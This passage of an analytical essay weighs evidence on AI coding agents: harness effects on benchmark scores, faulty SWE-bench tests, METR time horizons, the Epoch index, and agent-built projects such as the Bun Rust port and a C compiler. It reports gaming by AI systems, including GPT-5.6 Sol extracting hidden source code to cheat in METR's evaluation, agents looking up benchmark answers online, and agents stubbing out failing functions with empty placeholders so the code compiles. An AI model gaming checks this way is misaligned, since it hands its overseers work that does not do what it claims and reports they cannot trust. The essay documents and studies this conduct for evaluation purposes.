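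OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

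Measuring the trend from one model to the next requires keeping the harness the same. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same set of games, a very large gain of about 55 points. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which combines the effects of a new model and a new harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

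The 99.9 percent score reflects what the model can do with the setup its maker intends, which is more relevant to the task claim. But it is almost no evidence about how agents compare with chatbots. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT as well as in Codex, so the memory that raised the score is available in an ordinary conversation. Both harnesses also put the model in a loop with the game, and neither lets it write and run programs. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that allowed the model to run code. Astra used it to write maze solvers and small libraries for particular games, but ARC Prize treats those runs as the work of the model and its tools together.

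Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, an older model with an official score of 30.16 percent, scored 99.95 percent in the vendor's own harness. If the result holds up, the top score may not require Astra. But the vendor measured it to advertise its own product, so it deserves little weight until someone else reproduces it.

### What a pass is worth

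All the SWE-bench figures rely on hidden tests to determine whether a problem was solved, but these tests have turned out to be unreliable, since wrong solutions can pass and correct ones can fail.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the 500 Verified problems, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

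That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 that OpenAI did not audit were all sound. A model with no inside knowledge would then struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, evidently because the projects' public code was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it referred to a parameter from a later version of Django that the tests required but the issue did not specify.

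OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken. The leading models' pass rate had meanwhile risen to 80.3 percent, which is more than the share of sound tasks. Depending on which count is right, at least 8 to 14 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Models can pass broken tasks because some tests accept incomplete work, and because a model may guess or remember what a hidden test requires.

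These faults distort a comparison of two harnesses less than a headline score, because an impossible test lowers the model's score in both harnesses and a memorised fix raises it in both. Internet access is an exception, since it lets an agent cheat in ways a chatbot without tools can't. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task.

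Code that passes its tests fairly may still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' own tests in 38 percent of its runs (±19 points). METR staff closely reviewed 15 of the pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had gaps in documentation or formatting errors. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for such tasks.

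METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 pull requests by five models on 95 Verified problems. The maintainers, who decide what gets merged into these projects, did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent. METR treated that rate as a measure of how strict or erratic the reviewers were and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

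After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

Both studies gave the agent a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the second study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the results don't cover the models behind the November claims. They still weaken the case for inferring the output claim from a benchmark score, because someone has to spend time making passing code acceptable.

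### Dividing the credit

Newer models do much better in the same harness. METR's maintainer study used one harness for all its models, and the number of problems with solutions that passed the tests rose from 30 of 95 with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, though memorised fixes may account for part of that rise. Harness changes have also been tested with the same model. In 2024, letting a model work in a loop with tools instead of giving a single answer improved results a great deal, but in 2026 METR could detect no gain from replacing a decent loop with a commercial product. On this evidence, the harness explains much of the difference between chatbots and agents on benchmarks, but better models explain more of the improvement in agents since then than harness changes do.

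The score can't be divided into a percentage from the model and a percentage from the harness. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the CORE-Agent harness and 78 percent with Claude Code. The previous Opus model, 4.1, scored 42 percent with Claude Code, so changing the model adds 36 points, just as changing the harness does. Someone who saw only one of these comparisons would credit the whole gain to whichever part changed, but the high score needed both Opus 4.5 and Claude Code.

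In the SWE-agent table, too, which model fixed more bugs depended on the setup. With retrieval alone, Claude 3 Opus solved almost three times as many problems as GPT-4 Turbo. Inside SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus solved fewer than GPT-4 Turbo.

Training, as Willison suggested, makes this worse. A model trained in one harness learns habits that suit that harness, such as when to run the tests, how to phrase a command, and what will be in its memory later. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to continue from summaries. If such a model runs in a harness that discards its reasoning, its score drops partly because it wasn't trained to work that way. When the reasoning is kept again, the gain seems to come from the harness, although the model learned the skill of using that reasoning in training.

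A chatbot condition has the same problem. If researchers take the tools away from a 2026 model, it may do worse than a model trained only for conversation, and the comparison would exaggerate what agents add. The comparison could also understate what agents add, because a model that has learned from millions of test runs to anticipate errors will write better code on the first try, even in a chat window. The chatbot's score would then include some of the benefit of training in a harness.

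## Trend data on whether progress changed course

Testing the trend claim requires a measure that covers several years of models. Most benchmarks don't last that long because the leading models soon solve almost all their tasks. The two longest series are METR's time horizons, which go back to models from 2019, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

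METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is

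p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so if β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people also start each task without prior familiarity, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new hire's time. An agent doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

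METR runs current models in a loop with tools, so its series compares newer agents with older ones. That makes it useful for testing the trend claim, but not for comparing agents with chatbots.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. No model has been tested on all of them, so Epoch estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit the known scores. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared if some other models were tested on both sets. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

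An ECI point may represent different amounts of capability at different places on the scale. The essay *General capability* compares ECI points to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A bend in the ECI line could therefore come partly from the assumptions that set the spacing between points.

### Progress sped up in 2024

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both sets.

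| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter when measured over more recent periods, which suggests that progress sped up. But the estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three oldest models.

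Growth in the best ECI score also sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90 percent in the yearly rate. In METR's series, Epoch AI found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024.

Both dates are too early for the coding agents that people credit with the change. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and the supposed inflection came nine months later. The dates are closer to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. April is still five months before that release, but the fitting method may explain the gap. If scores jump and then climb faster, fitting two lines that have to meet can place the breakpoint before the jump. Epoch AI has also cautioned that a real acceleration may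 be more gradual than a single breakpoint implies.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation more directly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

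A fourth series, from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is more like a person repeatedly asking a chatbot for code than like an agent at work. The result is consistent with the idea that recent training has mainly improved how models work with tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

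The effects of reasoning and agents are also hard to separate, because companies increased reinforcement learning, computing per answer and private reasoning within the same few months. Willison credits reinforcement learning for the reliability of the late-2025 agents, and data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that it mattered a great deal. The data cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those three years came from later training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, after the supposed inflection. OpenAI admits that the test data were limited, and Ord suspects that the measurement method produced the shape of OpenAI's graph.

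METR's time-horizon measure may exaggerate the acceleration of 2024. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models' time horizons rose through this flat range during 2024, from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about 40 for o1, so some of their rapid progress may have required little gain in ability. By the same reasoning, each doubling since then represents a larger gain in ability than the doublings of 2024.

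### Two checks on late 2025

A faster pace was visible before anyone spoke of a November inflection. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He saw no very large jumps.

GPT-5, released on 7 August, scored 150.0 on ECI, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, scored 154.7. A gain of 4.7 points in 126 days is about 14 points a year, which matches the trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 154.0, which gives the same rate. But Epoch AI's interval for Gemini runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a jump equal to two or three months of progress could go unnoticed.

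METR's series shows a similar result but is noisier. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days later on 24 November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a doubling time of about 190 days, slower than the recent trend.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon on 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 315 minutes |
| 131 days | 381 minutes |
| 89 days | 500 minutes |

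All three predictions fall inside METR's interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that interval is 2.3 times the estimate, a difference equal to five months of progress at the 131-day rate. GPT-5's interval, 117 to 480 minutes, adds more uncertainty. Some of the error should cancel out in the comparison because both models did the same tasks, but the choice of tasks can still reverse the conclusion. On METR's old set, the horizon rose from 138 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 for Opus 4.5, a doubling time of about 100 days, which is faster than Greenblatt's estimate.

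Neither series, then, shows a jump in November 2025. ECI makes a large one unlikely, while METR's data can't settle the matter.

### Horizons outgrow the tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. That gain would have taken roughly five months at the 131-day rate, or three and a half at the 89-day rate. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

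The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its true horizon might have been no longer than the estimate for Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the Opus 4.6 estimate was, and concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

The noise comes from a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50 percent point to estimate it, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In its February 2026 progress report, METR called the whole set "nearly saturated".

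With so little data at the top, the estimates depend on details of the curve fitting. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following thin data too closely. The penalty flattens the curve, so for a model that passes most tasks, the curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate. METR's January figures, including those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

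In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 16 hours would take 4.6 months if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and almost seven months if it doubled every 131 days. Mythos came about four and a half months after Opus 4.5, so it was at least on the faster trend, and could be well above it because 16 hours is a lower bound.

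GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model in the ReAct harness. The model's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. The range from 11 to 270 hours covers about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time, so the figures are no use for detecting a change of pace.

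The spring models did not make the fitted trend noticeably steeper. According to a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, METR's data up to April 2026 give a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. The January figure was 131 days, although the March correction also affects that comparison.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on some capabilities remains exponential but models are weaker at work requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

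### Signs of a faster pace since October 2025

The best evidence for a break near the supposed inflection comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including scores for three internal models stronger than any released. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) METR estimates the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that attribution.

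The shape of the break is uncertain. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Forum user dprkay replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

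One company can also speed up without the whole field doing so. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leaders. According to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 a year for the field since late 2024.

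Even if Anthropic's pace did double in October, this can hardly explain what programmers noticed in the following weeks. The new slope is about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, compared with roughly 15 before. By the release of Opus 4.5, less than two months later, the faster pace would have added only about two points more than the old one.

### The sceptics and the reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to METR's Mythos result with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the graph covers only software tasks, and that many recent gains probably come from harnesses and other conventional software around the model. He adds that Mythos was not far off trend on ECI, a broader measure.

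His point about ECI is direct evidence against a break in the trend. The low bar of 50 percent success affects how useful a time horizon is, but METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent. Naam puts Mythos at about four hours on the 80 percent chart, which is a quarter or less of its 50 percent horizon and further from the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The argument about harnesses is weaker here, since METR could not detect a gain when it replaced its plain harnesses with Claude Code or Codex.

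A year earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus had altogether rejected the time people take to do a task as a measure of its difficulty. Fithian's analysis partly supports him, because human time predicts little about difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range the two rise together fairly regularly. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the tasks because a program can score them, they involve no other people, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He also objects that METR's sample of human workers is small and biased.

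Naam compares the benchmarks with real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers, he estimates the 80 percent horizon, the length of task on which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted.

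METR expected specialists to be up to ten times faster than its hired workers on some tasks, but that would explain only part of the gap in level. The evidence on growth is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's curve with β at 1, those gains imply a doubling time of about four to five months, close to the benchmark's 131 days. This calculation is rough because, as OpenAI warns, staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

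Both trends can be real if agents are improving at long jobs faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. In that case, β falls and the 50 percent horizon grows faster than the 80 percent horizon.

### Why a smooth curve can feel like a break

A steady rise in the horizon can make a particular kind of job worth delegating when it wasn't before. On METR's curve with β at 1, the rise from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 320 for Opus 4.5 increases the success rate on four-hour tasks from 47 to 57 percent. If instructing and checking the agent take half as long as the job itself, as in the earlier example, delegation breaks even at a 50 percent success rate, so these tasks become worth delegating even though the horizon grew by only a little more than half a doubling.

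## Case reports of large projects done by agents

Several people have given agents jobs that would take a human team months, far longer than almost any task in METR's set. These cases are directly relevant to the task claim, because one real success is enough to show that a task is possible.

The strongest cases are three programs from 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how agents translated Bun, his toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a compiler that agents wrote at the company in February. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes a web browser that agents wrote at Cursor in January. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the main counterexample in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended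 AI research?*, where they gave agents research questions instead of programs to write.

| Project | Model | Agents at once | Time | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | mostly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 | about 64 at peak | 11 days | about $165,000 |
| C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | two weeks | just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | GPT-5.2 and others | about 2,000 at peak | about a week for the longest run | trillions of tokens, no price given |
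| Two research papers | Claude Opus 4.8 | one per paper, plus helpers | six days | less than half of a $3,000 budget each |

### Translating a program that already worked

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and a long list of memory bugs, such as using memory the program had already released. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand, while making no other improvements, and says Bun would never have done that.

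He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then he ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave tasks to many agents. Typically one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the code change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. Once the agents had sorted out how the parts depended on each other, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents. The agents then turned to Bun's own tests, which are in TypeScript and so run equally well against the old and new versions. On Linux, the tests make almost 1.4 million checks. The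 number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms, and he says he skipped and deleted none of them.

During the port, agents that shared a copy of the code ran commands that undid each other's work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He dealt with such problems by changing the instructions instead of correcting the code himself. The finished port had 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work), all of which the team has since fixed. In one, a leftover placeholder value lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit.

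Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison (2026) found the new version number inside his own copy. But Sumner, the only engineer who supervised the work, had written the original Bun, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. He also discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

### Writing a compiler against a reference

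Carlini wanted the agents to write a new C compiler that could build Linux. They had no internet access and could use no outside code except Rust's standard library. No agent was in charge of the others. Each one claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work and merged it, and a fresh session then replaced it.

Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to block commits that broke existing features. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same Linux bug and overwrote each other's fixes, he used GCC, the established open-source compiler, to compile most of the files and the new compiler to compile a random remainder. If Linux then failed to run, the problem was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could work on a different bug.

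The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, builds Linux for three processor families and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations but didn't fully succeed, because fixes frequently broke something else. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes design more important.

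Carlini had given earlier Claude 4 models the same project. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could. This is some of the best evidence that models crossed a threshold in late 2025, though it suggests they crossed a second one soon afterwards. It isn't a clean comparison of models, because Carlini calls the team of parallel agents a new approach and doesn't say what harness the earlier models had.

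### A browser that did not compile

In Lin's first design, agents with equal status claimed tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, and they avoided the difficult tasks. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners divided up the work, workers did it, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Nobody could steer a run once it had started.

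Cursor announced that its agents had written over a million lines of code for a web browser and showed the browser on screen, but never stated that it worked. Two days later, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes reported 34 errors when trying to compile it (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and Cursor had not pointed to any version that did.

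In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explains that Cursor deliberately tolerated small errors, because agents would have had to wait for each other if every commit had to compile. He says other agents soon fixed the errors and the error rate stayed stable. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment on coordination, but it left outsiders with no working program to judge. By the time of the interview, the browser could load Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and without JavaScript. The agents had copied in an existing library for some of the page layout, so the browser was not entirely "from scratch". Lin later wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor had never meant the browser for outside use.

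The critic then built another browser with a single Codex agent in three days. According to Willison (2026), it displays web pages with 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's project. The two browsers may differ a good deal in what they can display, but the comparison suggests that the number of agents and the number of lines are poor measures of what a project has achieved. It also suggests that one person steering a single agent can replace a great many agents.

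### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent worked on each question with web access and rented computing power, and researchers who had written the papers graded the results as conference reviewers would. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not recall the answers or look them up.

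The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but the engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in OpenClaw, the open-source harness. Kirgis and colleagues had polled their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

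The agents lacked research judgment. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days arguing that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot justify this conclusion.

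An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. I think a rejection is harder to act on than a compiler error, which usually identifies a line to fix, because it doesn't show which of several days' decisions was the mistake.

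Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to each question, and are co-authors of the study. Some of the core team are also known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The setup required a paper, so an agent could not simply report that it had failed. Repeating the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced similar failures, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and found more realistic data.

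The contrast with Bun may be partly due to the model, since the researchers could not test Fable 5, whose AI research abilities Anthropic deliberately limits. But the model can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6, which wrote the C compiler, is older than Opus 4.8, which failed at research.

### Tests as a check on agents

In all three programming projects, someone had already worked out what a correct result looked like. Bun's agents had the old program and its tests. The compiler's agents had large test suites and could compare their work with GCC's. The browser's agents had the official web specifications, the Rust compiler, and reference images to compare with their own screenshots. Such checks raise the repair rate, which strongly affects success over hundreds of steps. They also let agents work in parallel, since each failing test or compiler error can go to a different agent.

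Bun had the most thorough checks and the most useful result, while the browser had looser checks and a weaker result. The projects also differed in model, budget and supervision, so this comparison only suggests that more thorough checks lead to better results. Some projects don't need an existing program to copy. In an earlier experiment by some of the NeurIPS study's researchers, an agent with Opus 4.6 built and published an iPhone app on its own.

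Checks can also mislead. In Bun, empty placeholders got past the compiler, and Carlini warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect. Even 1.4 million checks missed 19 regressions. Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to keep. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the pull requests that had passed. Carlini calls the code Claude wrote for his compiler reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

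The tests also contain a lot of earlier human work. Sumner started Bun in 2021, so the 11-day port drew on years of decisions about how the program should behave. A team with few tests would have to write them first, and for a new product it might not know what to test.

### The same work through a chat window

In principle, a person could have copied all of Bun's files and error messages to and from a chatbot running the same model. Three engineers translating the code by hand for a year would work about 6,000 hours. The port took 6,502 commits, excluding merges, so the chatbot user would take the same total time at about 55 minutes per commit. That is enough for eleven rounds of copying, pasting and testing if each round takes five minutes. Four rounds per commit, one each for a writer, two reviewers and a fixer, would take about 2,200 hours.

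A chatbot might therefore pass even the practical test of whether using it is quicker than doing the work unaided. But counting commits may greatly understate the work. The agents' requests contained about 78 billion tokens. If the average request had 100,000 tokens, the agents made about 780,000 requests, which would take a person 13,000 hours at one minute each. A person could combine or skip many of those requests, but we don't know how many.

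The agents wrote 140 million tokens for the C compiler. If that output were split into 1,000-token answers and a person spent two minutes dealing with each, it would take them about 4,700 hours. Carlini doesn't estimate how long the work would take by hand, so there is no figure to compare this with.

The difference is clearer in calendar time. One person doing 2,200 hours of copying would need more than a year, and Bun's development would have to stop during that time or the translation would fall behind. Working around the clock, 64 agents took 11 days. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep the Zig version and continue fixing its bugs. The port is therefore stronger evidence that agents made the job worth doing than that they made it possible.

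On the research questions, a chatbot with an expert user might well have done better than the agents did alone, because the expert would probably have noticed that the data were too limited and suggested another approach. But the patient user in the strict test only runs code and carries text back and forth, so much of the credit for a better paper would belong to the expert.

### How much one case can prove

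One success is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed at such a job, and two rejected papers don't show that they can't do research.

People also choose which attempts to publish. Kirgis and colleagues make this objection to tests in which developers send AI-written papers to conferences, because the developers can report the acceptances and leave out the rejections. The objection applies equally to ports and compilers. Anthropic sells the model behind two of the three programs, and Cursor sells a coding agent. Carlini's post is more credible than most advertising because he describes the compiler's failures in detail and published its source code. The outside checks are stronger evidence still. Lattner read the compiler's code, Willison looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, and embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser.

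The bills are a poor guide to what typical users would pay. Sumner's $165,000 covers only model usage, at list price, up to the merge. It excludes his own time, the later repairs and 11 rounds of security review. Sumner and Carlini were also experts who could redesign the process when it failed, so estimating typical gains requires data on many ordinary developers. Someone with an unfamiliar codebase, few tests and a budget of a few hundred dollars can't infer much from either project.

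## Records of how people use agents

Usage records cover far more people than the case reports do, and few of those people have Sumner's or Carlini's expertise. The records can show whether people give agents work that they didn't give to chatbots, but not whether a chatbot would have failed at that work, because they only include what people chose to do.

### Traces on GitHub

Many agents leave traces in the codebases they work on. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit. Developers also write instruction files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness passes to the model. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compiled almost 200 such signs for 63 agents and searched for them in 128,018 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each project had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and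 5,000 lines of code. The researchers checked samples of about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and pull requests, and found very few clear false alarms.

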